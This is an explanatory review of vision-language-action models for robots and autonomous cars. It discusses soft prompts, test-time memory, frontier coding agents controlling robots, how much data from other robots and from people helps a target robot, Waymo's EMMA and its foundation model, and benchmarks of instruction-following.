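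A new robot needs a new soft prompt, which has to be trained on recordings. Zheng and colleagues first train only the new prompt, then train it together with the rest of the model. This reached a 95.8% success rate on Simpler-WidowX. When they adjusted only 9 million parameters, about 1% of the model, the success rate was 93% on LIBERO, an easier benchmark, but only 54% on Simpler-WidowX.

*Qwen-VLA* (2026), from Alibaba's Qwen team, relies on written descriptions instead. Each follows a fixed template that gives the robot's name, whether it has one arm or two, any waist or mobile base, the number of commands per second and the number of actions to predict. All robots share the same output channels. The first channel may be a movement of the gripper on one robot and a joint angle on another, and the network must infer which from the text.

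Anyone can write such a description for a new robot in a minute without changing the model's weights, and the team says a new robot requires only this replacement text. But the template contains no arm lengths or joint limits, and a robot's name is of little use to a model that has never trained on that robot. The model also outputs values between −1 and 1, and the ranges that convert them into real movements come from recordings.

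Qwen-VLA reached 73.7% on Simpler-WidowX after reinforcement learning in that benchmark's simulator, and the same model also controlled the robots in three other benchmarks. Its success rate was 26.6% on a benchmark of moving objects that it hadn't been trained on. These are the developers' own figures for the whole system, so they don't show how much the written descriptions contributed. In their direct comparison, Zheng and colleagues found that soft prompts worked better, but they were testing their own method.

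### A video as the prompt

Sometimes the easiest way to specify a task is to show it. Language models can pick up a new task from examples in the prompt, which researchers call in-context learning. Robots have lacked the memory to do this. Most VLAs use only the current images or a few recent ones, and π0.7 uses six frames, one second apart. Adding more history can also hurt performance. In *RoboTTT*, Jiang, Chebotar and colleagues (2026) gave Nvidia's GR00T N1.7 one earlier frame, and its score on assembling a toy car fell from 57% to 39.5%. They suspect the model learned misleading links between past and present.

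RoboTTT, which was a finalist for the best paper award at the 2026 Conference on Robot Learning, extends GR00T N1.7's memory to about 8,000 time steps, or more than four minutes. It adds a small network, f, to each layer of the part that produces actions. The weights of these small networks, W, keep changing while the robot works:

W_t = W_(t−1) − η ∇_W ‖ f_W(K_t) − V_t ‖²

O_t = f_(W_t)(Q_t)

K_t, V_t and Q_t are three summaries of what is happening at time t, and training determines what goes into them. The first line adjusts W slightly so that the input K_t produces the output V_t, and η controls the size of the adjustment. The second line retrieves what the small network has stored for the input Q_t and passes the result, O_t, to the rest of the model. The memory has a fixed size, so the robot doesn't slow down as the history grows. All the other weights stay frozen, and W returns to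 its starting value at the beginning of each run, so the robot doesn't keep what it learned in earlier runs.

To test whether a video can serve as a prompt, the researchers filmed a person assembling an electrical circuit by hand, then gave the robot the video and the words "assemble circuit". The words were the same for every circuit, so the robot could only learn from the video which parts to use and in what order. It built the right circuit in 6 of 10 trials, while a model with a simpler kind of memory never did. With only ten trials, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 30% to 80%.

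The robot learned circuits from six hours of robot demonstrations on 20 circuits, with 5 to 20 human videos for each, not from a single video. The test used new arrangements of the same kinds of parts. Jiang and colleagues trained the memory on 16 of Nvidia's GB200 processors, then fine-tuned the whole model for each task on eight. The fine-tuned model runs on a single desktop graphics card. Training with longer histories raised the average score across three tasks from 43.9% with about 1,000 steps of history to 71.5% with 8,000. But on the longest task, a five-minute assembly in ten stages, RoboTTT fully succeeded in only 2 of 10 trials, and the other models never did.

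Like π0.7, RoboTTT can use bad actions as information without learning to imitate them, but it does this through memory instead of labels. Operators took over whenever the robot made a mistake, and training normally uses only their corrections. Jiang and colleagues also let the mistakes update the model's memory, but still trained it to copy only the corrections. This improved RoboTTT's score on the toy car by 36%, while ordinary training on the corrections improved the two models with memory by 13% on average. When GR00T N1.7, which has no memory, was trained to copy the mistakes too, it did no better than with the corrections alone.

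*Test-Time Training as Residual Memory for Robot Policies* (2026) proposes that the memory keep only what the robot cannot recover from its current view or from a separate store of past observations.

### Coding agents that run robots

Frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models, can already use software tools and write code. Some researchers now connect them to robots without changing their weights, which avoids the cost of further training. In Nvidia's account of the November 2026 Conference on Robot Learning, Docca describes the rise of this "agentic robotics" as one of the main themes.

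The systems differ in what the frontier model outputs. *Bridging Frontier Reasoning and Robot Execution* (2026) distinguishes four kinds of output: instructions for a trained policy, programs that call a fixed set of functions, geometric guides, and joint commands. Google's Gemini Robotics ER 2 gives instructions to a VLA, which it calls as a tool. GR00T 2 also has an interface that lets agents run its skills in sequence and recover from errors.

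At the other extreme, the frontier model controls the robot directly, using only its ordinary ability to write. *AgentRoboCritic* (2026) defines this as a loop in which the model receives the instruction, the current image and the history, writes a numerical command as text, and gets a new image after the robot has moved.

A prompt can adapt a general model to robot tasks without retraining. *VIA* (2026) connected two coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, to simulated and real robots. Success with Codex rose from 38% with the model Terra 5.6 to 73% with Sol 5.6 and 100% with Astra 6, so the robots improved as OpenAI's general models did. Demonstrations can also go into the prompt as plain text. Adding a list of example positions for the arm to pass through raised success on simulated tasks from 62% to 76% with Claude Code and from 68% to 74% with Codex.

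*Embo-Harness* (2026) studied the software that links a frontier model to a robot. Its best design gives the model good images and tools and avoids hand-written plans and skills. It reached 83.3% on the RoboLab-120 benchmark, 26.2 percentage points above the strongest earlier result, and succeeded in 15 of 20 trials on real robots without any demonstrations. Performance depended more on locating the target accurately than on working out the joint movements, so a model that misjudges a cup's position by a few centimetres may plan a sound movement to the wrong place.

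An agent can also store what it learns as code. In *Make Code as Policy Great Again* (2026), agents write a set of robot tools, and an agent with frozen weights then uses them one at a time, deciding what to do next after each tool finishes. Engineers can read and test such tools, which they can't do with weights. But if a cup slips while a tool is running, the agent can't choose a different action until the tool finishes.

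Direct control also costs money on every run. *VIA* reports a cost of a few dollars per successful attempt on most tasks. At $3 per dish, a robot that put away 200 dishes a day would cost $600 a day in fees, whereas a trained policy runs on a computer that its owner pays for once. Calling a large model before every command is also slow. The delay hardly matters when objects stay still, but it is a problem when the robot has to react quickly, such as to catch a falling dish.

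For a task that a robot will repeat thousands of times, the frontier model may therefore be more useful for generating training demonstrations. *Bridging Frontier Reasoning and Robot Execution* gives an agent five successful demonstrations of a task and has it produce more on a real arm. The agent must separately report its fees, the total time and the time the robot spent moving. Developers could then train a smaller, faster policy on such demonstrations and pay the frontier model's fees only once.

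## What is gained from data from other robots, people and the web?

Robot recordings are scarce, so developers also train their models on data from other robots, video of people at work, and pictures and text from the web. A good result from such a model doesn't show that every source helped. A robot that folds a shirt after training on a million recordings from other robots might have learned the task from a tenth of them, or done better without the worst ones.

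### How to measure a transfer gain

Let T be the data from the target, the robot that will do the job, and let X be the data from another source. S is the success rate of a model trained on whatever stands in the brackets. The transfer gain is

G = S(T + X) − S(T)

where T is the same in both terms. To take an invented example, suppose a laboratory has 50 demonstrations of its robot putting cups in a sink, and a model trained on these alone succeeds in 60% of trials. With 1,000 recordings from a different robot added, it succeeds in 72%, a gain of 12 percentage points. With 1,000 recordings from a crude simulator instead, it succeeds in 51%. That gain is −9 points, a case of negative transfer.

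The gain can also be measured in demonstrations saved. If the laboratory would need 110 demonstrations of its own to reach 72% without the other robot's recordings, those recordings saved it 60. This figure is often more useful than the gain in percentage points, because demonstrations cost money and because the gain in points depends on the starting level. A model that already succeeds 95% of the time can gain at most five points.

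These gains are hard to detect in small tests. With 20 trials of each model, the standard error of the difference between success rates of 60% and 72% is about 15 points, so a 12-point gain could easily be due to chance. Reducing the standard error to 6 points takes about 120 trials of each model, and few robot experiments include that many.

Many published results are not transfer gains in this sense. Some compare two finished models that also differ in size and design. Others test a robot with no data for the task. In those tests S(T) is presumably near zero, but nobody measured it.

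### Folding shirts on a robot that had no folding data

The Open X-Embodiment project ran the first large test of pooled robot data in 2023. It trained RT-1 on recordings from many laboratories and tried it on several of the contributors' robots. For laboratories with small datasets, the pooled model succeeded about 50% more often, on average, than the laboratory's own method. For laboratories with large datasets, it did no better than an RT-1 trained on the laboratory's data alone. Only a much bigger model, based on RT-2, benefited from the pooled data in those cases.

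In a harder test, Ai and colleagues at Physical Intelligence had the π0.7 model fold shirts with a pair of UR5e industrial arms, although none of the company's recordings of laundry folding came from that robot. Most came from a light two-armed robot. The UR5e arms are longer and much heavier, and they stand at the sides of the table instead of along one edge. For comparison, ten of the company's most experienced operators did the same task. They had an average of 375 hours of practice steering robots but had never folded a shirt with the UR5e arms. The operators completed 90.9% of the steps and succeeded in 80.6% of attempts, while π0.7 completed 85.6% of the steps and succeeded in 80% of attempts.

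Operators of the light robot often tilt the gripper to press the cloth against the table before lifting it. On the UR5e, π0.7 instead brought the gripper down vertically, which suits the way those arms are mounted. The generated subgoal images in the model's prompt also improved the result.

This is probably the most impressive result on transfer between robots so far, but matching the operators is a lower standard than it sounds, because they were on their first attempts and people usually improve quickly with practice. The model had also trained on recordings of the same UR5e arms doing other jobs, such as putting a bag in a backpack. Its training data lacked only the combination of this task and this robot.

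Ai and colleagues also tested easier combinations. When several kinds of robot had supplied data for setting a table, even the company's older π0.5 model did well on a robot that had supplied none. When the only data came from the UR5e pair and the target was the smaller robot, π0.5 did very badly, but its successor π0.6 still did adequately. The largest difference between robots was in bagging a shirt, where the training data came from the small two-armed robot and the test used a single UR5e arm. π0.7 did much better on this than both older models. The small robot holds the bag open with one arm and fills it with the other, whereas π0.7 had the taller UR5e drop the shirt in from above. Newer models seem to transfer across bigger differences in body, but π0.7 differs from its predecessors in too many ways to tell which change was responsible.

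### Describing movements in words

A robot that never appeared in the training data is harder still. *LAP* (Zha, Hancock and colleagues, 2026) tested five publicly released VLAs on three such robots: a Franka arm with an unfamiliar gripper and camera position, the six-jointed YAM arm, and a Kinova arm. None completed any task. Most also failed on a robot that was in their training data, and the exception had been fine-tuned for that robot.

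LAP (Language-Action Pre-training) is based on the premise that models fail on new robots partly because of how training represents movement. FAST tokens and numbered bins mean nothing to a VLM at first, so learning them can damage the general knowledge that would help on a new robot. LAP instead uses a fixed template, with no human annotators, to convert each recorded movement into a plain phrase, such as "move forward 3 cm, tilt forward 30 degrees", and trains the VLM to predict the phrase. Each phrase gives the total movement over a whole action chunk, rounded to whole centimetres or degrees. Half the phrases describe the movement relative to the robot's base and half relative to the gripper, and the prompt specifies which one is used.

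The phrases are only for training. On the robot, a separate action expert produces the precise movements 25 times a second, as in Physical Intelligence's models.

Zha and colleagues then trained comparison models with the same architecture and data, changing only how the VLM learned about movement. In these models, the VLM learned from movements written as FAST tokens or digits, or received no movement data. On the three new robots, LAP succeeded in 52% of trials on average, about twice the rate of the best comparison model. Each model had 20 trials on each of two tasks per robot, or 120 in all, so luck is unlikely to explain a gap this wide.

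LAP also needed fewer demonstrations than competing models. On a task where the YAM arm had to pick up a roll of tape and hang it on a rack, LAP reached about 50% task progress with 20 demonstrations, while the other models needed roughly 2.5 times as many, or about 30 more. The team achieved this without new recordings, by changing how it represented the movements in the same data from other robots.

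Zha and colleagues presented the work at the Robotics: Science and Systems conference in July 2026. The tests covered only single arms and fairly simple jobs, such as pulling a tissue from a box. A 52% success rate is also far too low for practical use, so a buyer would still have to collect demonstrations on the new machine.

### Learning from people's hands

People pick up cups all day, and recording them doing so takes a camera rather than a robot. But a hand looks and moves differently from a gripper, which makes it harder for robots to learn from these recordings. Many earlier projects tried to hide the difference, for example by drawing a robot arm over the human arm in each video frame.

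Kareer, Pertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Human to Robot Transfer in Vision-Language-Action Models*, treated the person as one more robot. They put a camera on each volunteer's head and one on each wrist, and software tracked the head's movement and the positions of 17 points on each hand. The hand's position and orientation, calculated from points on the palm, middle finger and ring finger, were used in place of the gripper's. The software didn't estimate how far the hand was open, so the model had to learn from robot data alone when to close the gripper.

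The team collected 14 hours of this material across four tasks. For each task, the human recordings contained something that the robot recordings lacked. The team then fine-tuned π0.5 on an equal mix of human data and robot data from the most similar task, and compared it with a version fine-tuned on the robot data only.

| Task | What only the human data showed | Robot data only | With human data |
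|---|---|---|---|
| Tidy a spice rack | The kitchen used in the test | 32% | 71% |
| Tidy a dresser | The home used in the test | 25% | 50% |
| Clear a table | New objects, such as kitchen tools | 53% | 63% |
| Pack eggs | Sorting them by colour | 57% | 78% |

The spice rack and dresser scores are success rates, while the table and egg scores are the share of items that ended up in the right place. The robot could already pick up an egg and put it in a carton, but without the human recordings its choice of carton was more or less random.

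These are transfer gains in the strict sense, between 10 and 39 points, from a few hours of recording per task. However, the volunteers repeated the same task the robot would do, sometimes in the same room, and kept their hands in view, so the recordings were much closer to demonstrations than ordinary web video would be.

The gains also depended on the model's earlier training. Kareer and colleagues repeated the comparison from six starting points, ranging from a VLM with no robot training to the full π0.5 mixture, with increasingly varied scenes and tasks in between. With no robot training, or with a quarter of the variety, the human recordings didn't help. On the dresser task, they still didn't help at half the variety and may have done harm. The gains appeared at 75% and above, and grew again when the earlier training included other kinds of robot. Differences in the models' internal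 activations may explain this. When plotted, the activations for human and robot recordings formed separate clusters in poorly trained models, but the clusters overlapped more as the variety increased.

In the table-clearing task, human recordings improved the target robot's performance about as much as 400 demonstrations, or about seven and a half hours, from a UR5 arm. Neither matched data from the target robot itself. In the egg and dresser tasks, though, human recordings worked nearly as well as a similar amount of target-robot data.

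In *EgoStudy*, Yuan, Guo and colleagues (2026) examined the effect of adding more human data without adding robot data. They trained a VLA and a world action model on between 1% and 100% of about 1,850 hours of first-person human video, using the same number of robot examples for every version.

Training on more video of people improved both models' predictions of where the robot's wrist should go. On recordings from a real two-handed robot, the error fell by 20.2% for the VLA and 18.8% for the world action model. Predictions of how the wrist should turn and where the fingertips should be didn't improve consistently. Yuan and colleagues suggest that hand-tracking software makes small errors, which obscure a slight turn of the wrist but not a long reach. Human and robot fingers also touch things differently, so a person's fingertips would be an imperfect guide even if the software tracked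 them without error.

A hundred times more human data therefore improved performance on actual tasks only modestly. In a simulated kitchen, the VLA's success rate rose from 38.3% to 43.8%, and the world action model's from 39.6% to 45.4%. With 240 trials each, the standard error of either difference is about 4.5 points, so neither gain is convincing alone, but the evidence is stronger because both success rates rose and the prediction errors fell too. Figure's gain from recordings of human behaviour was far larger, at 47 points in its own home trials, but the model and the chores were different.

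### A gripper in the hand

Developers can narrow the difference between human hands and robot grippers by having people collect data with a handheld gripper. A Universal Manipulation Interface (UMI) device is one such gripper, and it records its own movement while a person works in a real shop or kitchen. The data suits a robot because the device's fingers match the robot's, although the person holding it still takes the place of the robot's arm.

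The Chinese electronics company Xiaomi has taken this furthest. *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* describes a VLA trained on more than 100,000 hours of such recordings from homes, offices, factories and outdoor spaces. There was too much material to label by hand, so the company cut the recordings into pieces of equal length and had a VLM describe how the objects and grippers changed in each. This took about two weeks. A second stage of training, on more than 10,000 hours of data from various robots, taught the model to control real arms and follow ordinary instructions.

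Xiaomi reports that prediction errors fell as it added data and enlarged the model from 2.6 to 10.5 billion parameters. Versions with better first-stage training also succeeded more often on real robots in unfamiliar places. This would be important if independent researchers confirmed it, because language-model developers have used the same pattern to decide how much to spend on training.

Xiaomi's comparison with π0.5 is weaker evidence about the value of the data, because the two models differ in architecture as well as training data. In Xiaomi's own test, after fine-tuning on an average of less than 10 hours of recordings per task, its model succeeded in 75% of trials on four difficult tasks, while π0.5 succeeded in 40%. On RoboDojo, a simulated benchmark, Xiaomi reports an average score of 20.07 against a previous best of 13.07, so much remains unsolved even with 100,000 hours of training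 data.

### What the web contributes

Nearly every model in this field starts from a network already trained on web images and text, so the web's contribution is the hardest to isolate. The clearest test is still an old one from the RT-2 project, in which Brohan and colleagues trained one version from random starting weights on robot data alone. It did much worse than versions that began as a VLM. Keeping web data in the mix during robot training helped further.

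Newer results suggest that web data mainly supplies knowledge of what things are and what they are for. When Ai and colleagues tested π0.7 at an office desk, both it and the company's older models did well on ordinary instructions such as picking up a spoon. On requests like picking up the object one would use to eat soup, π0.7 did better than the older models, and better still when given subgoal images from a generator that had learned from web pictures. The generator had also been trained on robot recordings and human video, so the improvement from its images can't be attributed to web data alone.

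A model can learn what a spoon is for without learning how to move a robot. In Kareer and colleagues' experiment, the VLM with no robot training gained nothing from the recordings of people, even though it had presumably been trained on many photographs of human hands.

### When more robots make things worse

*Rethinking Visual-Language-Action Model Scaling* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested whether data from any robot helps every other robot, which would let developers pool all of it. The study trained a model of about 2.7 billion parameters on each of four data mixtures, each of which contained the one before it. It then fine-tuned every model on the same few demonstrations, with 5 per task for LIBERO and 50 per task for RoboCasa, both of which are simulated benchmarks.

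| Robot data before fine-tuning | LIBERO | RoboCasa |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.9% | 45.1% |
| Parts of Open X-Embodiment | 86.4% | 54.7% |
| The same, plus other real robots | 84.0% | 48.8% |
| The same, plus simulated robots | 83.7% | 49.6% |
| The same, plus joint-angle recordings | 84.5% | 50.0% |

Using the Open X-Embodiment data improved results on RoboCasa by 9.6 points, but adding all the other data cut this gain roughly in half. Wang and colleagues call this drop negative transfer and conclude that pooling very different robots causes "destructive interference". Every mixture still helped on average compared with using no robot data, so the extra sources did harm only relative to a smaller, better-chosen pool.

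Another possible explanation, besides interference, is that the additions diluted the most relevant data without teaching the model anything wrong. The full mixture holds about 180 million frames, but the training schedule that Wang and colleagues describe covers about 61 million, so the model saw only a third of the data. If the smaller mixtures had the same schedule, the model trained on Open X-Embodiment alone saw each of its recordings much more often. Those recordings include a large dataset from Franka arms, which LIBERO simulates and the team used in its real tests. If dilution was the cause, longer training or a larger model might recover the loss, as the bigger model did in the Open X-Embodiment project.

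Wang and colleagues ran their real-robot tests blind, a precaution few robotics papers take. Software hid the models' names, shuffled the order of the trials and started each one, so the operator recorded results without knowing which model had produced them. An operator who knows which model is running may place a cup a little more helpfully for their favourite, often without noticing.

In tests on a real Franka arm under these conditions, all four mixtures clearly beat the model with no robot pretraining. Adding simulated data lowered the scores on three of the four tasks: stacking bowls, filling a drawer and wiping a board. Each model had ten trials per task, too few to rank the mixtures with confidence.

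The study also compared ways of expressing a movement. "Three centimetres forward" can mean forward in the room or in the direction the gripper is pointing, and the reference point can be the start of the action chunk or the previous step. In simulation, pretraining helped most when movements were relative to the gripper and to the start of the chunk, raising scores by 2.6 points on LIBERO and 4.9 on RoboCasa. When movements were relative to the room and to the start of the chunk, pretraining lowered the LIBERO score by 0.9 points. Gripper-based movements probably transfer better because "forward" for the gripper means the same thing on robots mounted at different angles, while "forward" in the room does not.

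On the real robot, Wang and colleagues found no significant difference between the gripper-based and room-based forms, although they call the gripper-based form critical for transfer in their abstract. Measuring from the start of the chunk did matter, since every model that used step-by-step changes jittered in place and scored 0%. Ai and colleagues also saw no noticeable benefit from commanding gripper positions instead of joint angles when they tried it on π0.7's predecessors. How much the choice matters probably depends on the rest of the system.

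### Why some data transfers and some doesn't

The variety of the data seems to matter more than the amount. Ai and colleagues trained one version of π0.7 without a random 20% of the robot data, and another without the 20% that contained the most varied tasks. On short tasks that nobody had demonstrated, the second version did substantially worse. This fits what Kareer and colleagues found about varied pretraining, and it may explain part of Wang and colleagues' result if their additional robots mostly repeated similar movements in similar rooms.

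Results from Yuan and colleagues also suggest that variety in the training data helps. Models trained on film of people from a single collection made wrist errors 2.8 to 5.7 times as large as models trained on a similar amount from several collections. Yuan and colleagues caution that the robot side of the training also differed between the two, so variety may not account for the whole gap.

Labels also matter. Yuan and colleagues got better results when they cut long films into complete actions with a visible goal, and when the captions described each action in detail instead of giving only a verb and an object. A caption like "take cup" fits hundreds of different movements, so a model can't learn from it which features of a movement belong to the task and which to the person performing it. The speed and quality labels in π0.7's prompt address a similar problem.

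Finally, data from a person or another robot can only help with what the two bodies have in common. Which object to pick up and roughly where to move it are the same for most machines, but grip force and fingertip angle are specific to each hand. This is why training on recordings of people could teach a robot a new rule, sorting eggs by colour, but did not improve its finger movements.

Even a model that transfers well takes work to install on a new robot. Engineers have to place the cameras where the model can use them and convert its outputs into the units and axes that the arm expects. If the model outputs gripper positions, they also need software to work out the matching joint angles, and a multi-fingered hand needs the same for every finger. They then usually have to collect demonstrations. Google's figure of fewer than 200 demonstrations for a new two-armed body is encouraging, but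 Google hasn't said how many the same body would need without the earlier training, so nobody outside the company can calculate how many that training saves.

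## How is a general model turned into a driver?

A car is simpler to control than a robot hand. Most driving models output a path, a list of positions for the car to reach over the next few seconds, and ordinary control software turns it into steering and pedal commands. *Vision-Language-Action Models for Autonomous Driving* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) divides the models into two designs, both of which Waymo has built. In the first, a single model turns camera images into a path. In the second, a slow VLM guides a faster planner, much as Google pairs a planner with a VLA for robots.

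### EMMA, a driver made from Gemini

Hwang, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *EMMA*, fine-tuned the smallest version of Google's first Gemini model to drive, without adding parts to the network. EMMA's prompt contains images from cameras all around the car, a route command such as "turn left", and the car's recent positions as text. It outputs a list of the car's future positions, also as text.

In one example from the paper, the command is to go straight. Each position gives the distance ahead and the distance to the side in metres, with the car now at 0.00, 0.00. The prompt lists the car's last ten positions, the earliest 4.09 metres back, along with its recent speeds and accelerations. EMMA outputs 25 future positions, one for every fifth of a second, from "0.83, 0.01" to "31.83, 0.22". The gaps between positions grow from 0.83 to 1.69 metres, so the car would speed up from about 4 to 8.5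 metres a second while going almost straight.

Training on these paths needs no human labels, because any driving log already contains the positions the car later reached. EMMA writes these positions as plain text so that it can reuse as much as possible of what Gemini had already learned. This makes its answers longer than if each position had a special token, as in some earlier systems.

The same model can do other jobs when given different prompts. For "Detect every object in 3D", it produces a list of boxes, each with a position, size, heading and label such as "cyclist". Another prompt is used to find the lanes the car could take, and a third to check whether the road ahead is temporarily blocked.

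EMMA can also write out its reasons along with the path. It describes the scene, lists the important road users and what they are doing, and picks one of 12 decisions, such as "Brake, then keep low speed." Training with these reasons improved planning by 6.7%. Stating the decision improved planning by 3.0% on its own, while describing the scene contributed nothing. Writing the path before the reasons worked about as well, so the benefit probably comes from training on the reasons, not from writing them out while driving. These results don't show whether the reasons reflect how the model reached its path.

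### What EMMA's tests measured

Hwang and colleagues evaluated EMMA's planning in open-loop tests, which compare a predicted path with the one a car took in a recording. The prediction never moves a car, so an early mistake can't lead to a worse situation later. On nuScenes, a public dataset of 1,000 short scenes, the average errors over the next three seconds were:

| Model | Average error |
|---|---|
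| Small network that gets the car's own motion but no images | 0.35 m |
| EMMA's network, trained from random weights | 0.37 m |
| EMMA, starting from Gemini | 0.32 m |
| The same, with extra training on Waymo's driving data | 0.29 m |

EMMA set a record on the nuScenes benchmark, but a network that could not detect a red light came within three centimetres of that record. Hwang and colleagues acknowledge that simply extending the car's past motion solves many of the benchmark's scenes.

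On Waymo's own, larger benchmark, the best older model was off by 0.63 metres after five seconds, and EMMA by 0.68. Extra training on 24 million recorded driving scenarios cut EMMA's error to 0.61 metres, and adding the written reasons cut it to 0.54. The older models also had lidar and hand-made maps, while EMMA used only cameras.

The team then trained one model on planning, object detection and lane mapping together, and compared it with a separate model for each job. Detection improved by 5.5% (with a standard deviation of 1.1 points), lane mapping by 2.4% (0.8 points) and planning by only 1.4% (2.8 points). Planning got 1.4% worse when the team paired it with lane mapping alone. In the paper's abstract, the team claims improvements in all three areas, but the planning result could easily be noise. Learning to plan seems to have helped EMMA detect objects, but there is only weak evidence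 of the reverse.

EMMA also had practical limits, and Waymo does not use it to drive passengers. It could process at most four frames of video, too few to keep track of a cyclist who disappeared behind a van several seconds ago. It did not use lidar or radar, because the models it builds on usually cannot process them. It needed a lot of computation, and even a version optimised for speed, with no written reasons, produced only three plans a second, so a car on a freeway at 30 metres a second would cover 10 metres between plans. Nothing guaranteed that EMMA's planned path would agree with the objects it reported.

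### The model in Waymo's taxis

Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes the Waymo Foundation Model, which the company uses in cars that carry the public. A sensor-fusion encoder combines camera, lidar and radar data over time to detect what is around the car. A driving VLM, which Waymo trained using Gemini and fine-tuned on its own driving data, interprets camera images of unusual scenes. Both feed a "world decoder", which predicts what other road users will do, maps the road and generates paths for the car.

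Waymo gives the example of a burning vehicle ahead. The lanes past it may be physically clear, so a system that only measures free space could drive by. The vision-language model (VLM) can signal that the car should take another route or turn around, but it doesn't steer. *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (Waymo, 2026) states that VLMs are too slow for real-time control and lack sufficient spatial awareness on their own.

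The design is a compromise between modular and end-to-end driving. The parts pass each other embeddings, which are long lists of numbers whose meaning the network learns in training. Embeddings can keep details that a labelled box would leave out, and training can adjust all the parts together. The model also outputs ordinary objects and lanes, and a separate system in the car uses information of this kind to check each path.

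The full model is too big to run in a car, so Waymo uses distillation, in which a large "teacher" model trains a smaller "student" to reproduce its outputs. Those outputs can contain more information than a driving log. A log might show only that a driver passed a parked van on the left, while the teacher's output can also indicate that waiting behind it would have been reasonable. Waymo says students trained this way benefit more from increased scale, but gives no figures.

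Waymo trains three kinds of teacher, each with its own students:

- The driver generates the car's path, and its student runs on board.
- The simulator creates traffic and sensor data for practice and testing.
- The critic searches driving logs for poor behaviour, such as uncomfortable braking.

When the critic flags an incident, Waymo generates a better response, trains the driver on it and tests the updated driver in simulation before release. Waymo also trains the driver in the simulator by reinforcement learning.

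Waymo says the critic keeps the driver from "grading its own homework." But both derive from the same foundation model, so if that model misjudges some kind of hazard, the critic may miss the driver's resulting mistakes.

Tsui (2026) reports in *ML at Waymo* that Waymo's cars had driven more than 170 million miles with no human driver through December 2025, and Waymo reported more than 200 million in its August post. These totals include miles driven over several years with earlier software that relied on many small specialised models. Waymo also doesn't state in its posts how often the VLM changes what a car does, so the mileage is weak evidence about the VLM's value.

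### A simulator that can generate an elephant

The Waymo World Model generates scenes for testing and does not drive. Waymo (2026) built it on Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model that generates interactive 3D environments and was trained on a huge and varied collection of videos. Waymo then trained it further to output both camera images and lidar data in the form its own sensors would produce.

Engineers can control a simulation in three ways. They can change the car's actions, for example to test whether it could safely have proceeded at a junction where it yielded. They can move other road users, redraw the road or change the traffic lights. Or they can describe a change in words, such as snow or nightfall. The model can also convert an ordinary dashcam video into a simulation of what a Waymo car's sensors would have recorded there.

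Older simulators often rebuild a recorded drive in 3D, and the images degrade when the simulated car leaves the path the real one took. A generative model can fill in the missing view. It can also produce scenes that Waymo's cars have never recorded, including a tornado, a flooded cul-de-sac and an elephant in the road.

For those scenes, however, Waymo has no recordings of its own to check the simulation against. If the lidar returns from the simulated elephant are wrong, a car could pass the test and still fail on the street. Waymo claims to have the most realistic simulator so far, but it bases this on internal benchmarks, according to Axios' *Robotaxis are learning to drive in an AI-simulated world* (2026). Waabi, a Canadian self-driving company, reports a 99.7% realism score for its simulator, also measured by its own method.

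### Tesla and Wayve

Tesla and Wayve both use end-to-end networks, according to Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026). Tesla relies on cameras alone. Neither company has described the network in its cars in as much detail as Waymo described EMMA, so outsiders can't tell how much language or web data contributed to either network.

Tesla runs robotaxis on its system, and car owners use it as driver assistance that they have to supervise. Wayve plans to reach the public mainly through carmakers. Nissan said in 2025 that it would use Wayve's software for driver assistance from its 2027 financial year. Wayve's researchers have published more than Tesla's, including SimLingo, a research model that takes camera images and language instructions.

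Srikanth Thirumalai, who runs Waymo's onboard software, told Axios that the purely end-to-end systems Waymo had tried did not meet its safety bar at the scale it operates. His account carries some weight because Waymo has more driverless experience than anyone else. But Waymo has published no figures from those trials, and Axios points out that the standards Waymo wants the industry to adopt would also favour Waymo because of its head start.

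### Two open models

Nvidia intends carmakers to distill Alpamayo 2 Super into smaller models that run on its in-car chip, rather than use it to drive cars directly. The Decoder's *Nvidia bets big on physical AI at GTC Taipei* reports that the model has 32 billion parameters, up from 10 billion in the previous generation, and uses cameras covering the whole area around the vehicle. It outputs a path, a written explanation and a "meta-action" such as "yield" or "lane change", which goes to a separate planner. Nvidia gave no reliable comparison with Waymo's or Tesla's systems.

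*Qwen-Drive-1.0* (2026), from Alibaba's Qwen team and Huazhong University of Science and Technology, is small enough that it might run on board a car. Its developers released the weights for research and call the model an initial step. It adds two parts to a vision-language model with 4 billion parameters. A perception head produces 3D boxes and a map that engineers can inspect. A planning expert with 1.1 billion parameters uses flow matching to turn noise into a path of 50 positions over five seconds.

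The planning expert differs slightly from the action expert in π0. It outputs a guess at the finished path, τ̂₁, instead of a direction, and the software calculates the direction from it:

v = (τ̂₁ − τ_t) / (1 − t)

Here τ_t is the current noisy path, and t runs from 0 (noise) to 1 (finished). If a position is at 6 metres, the guess is 10 metres and t is 0.5, the direction is (10 − 6) / (1 − 0.5) = 8. The remaining half of the process then adds the missing 4 metres. The developers say this makes training less sensitive to sensor errors in recordings from different cars.

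Training has four stages. The first trains only the perception head, with the VLM frozen. This gave limited results, which suggests that a VLM's web training doesn't provide enough 3D information for driving. The second stage therefore trains the VLM and the head together, with general images and text mixed in so that the VLM keeps its broader knowledge. The third stage freezes the VLM again and trains the planning expert on recorded paths. A recording shows only one of several acceptable paths, so the fourth stage uses reinforcement learning to reward paths that avoid collisions, stay on the road and make progress.

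The developers report that the model scored 90.7 out of 100 on NAVSIM, a test in which the other traffic doesn't react to the car. It scored 7.91 on Waymo's benchmark of rare situations, which uses human ratings of possible paths on a scale up to 10. They also report "promising potential" in AlpaSim, Nvidia's closed-loop simulator, where the model's actions change what happens next.

### Do driving models obey instructions?

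A passenger may want to tell a car to stay behind a truck, or to park in a particular space. A model might appear to follow such an instruction while doing what it would have done anyway. *Language2Drive* (You, Fan and colleagues, 2026) tests for this by running each scene twice with different instructions. At a junction, for example, the car is told to turn left in one run and to go straight in the other. Both actions are safe and possible, and the runs are otherwise the same at the start. A model that always turns left succeeds on half of these runs, but never on both runs in a pair.

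The benchmark has 64 pairs in CARLA, an open driving simulator. Each instruction has three wordings, for a total of 384 runs per model. Another 30 pairs, with one wording per instruction, run in AlpaSim, on streets reconstructed from real recordings. The instructions range from single turns to sequences such as visiting two parking spaces in order. The researchers first confirmed that a driver with access to the hidden targets could complete both halves of every pair.

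| Model | CARLA: single instructions | CARLA: both in a pair | AlpaSim: single instructions | AlpaSim: both in a pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpamayo 2 Super | – | – | 13.3% | 0% |
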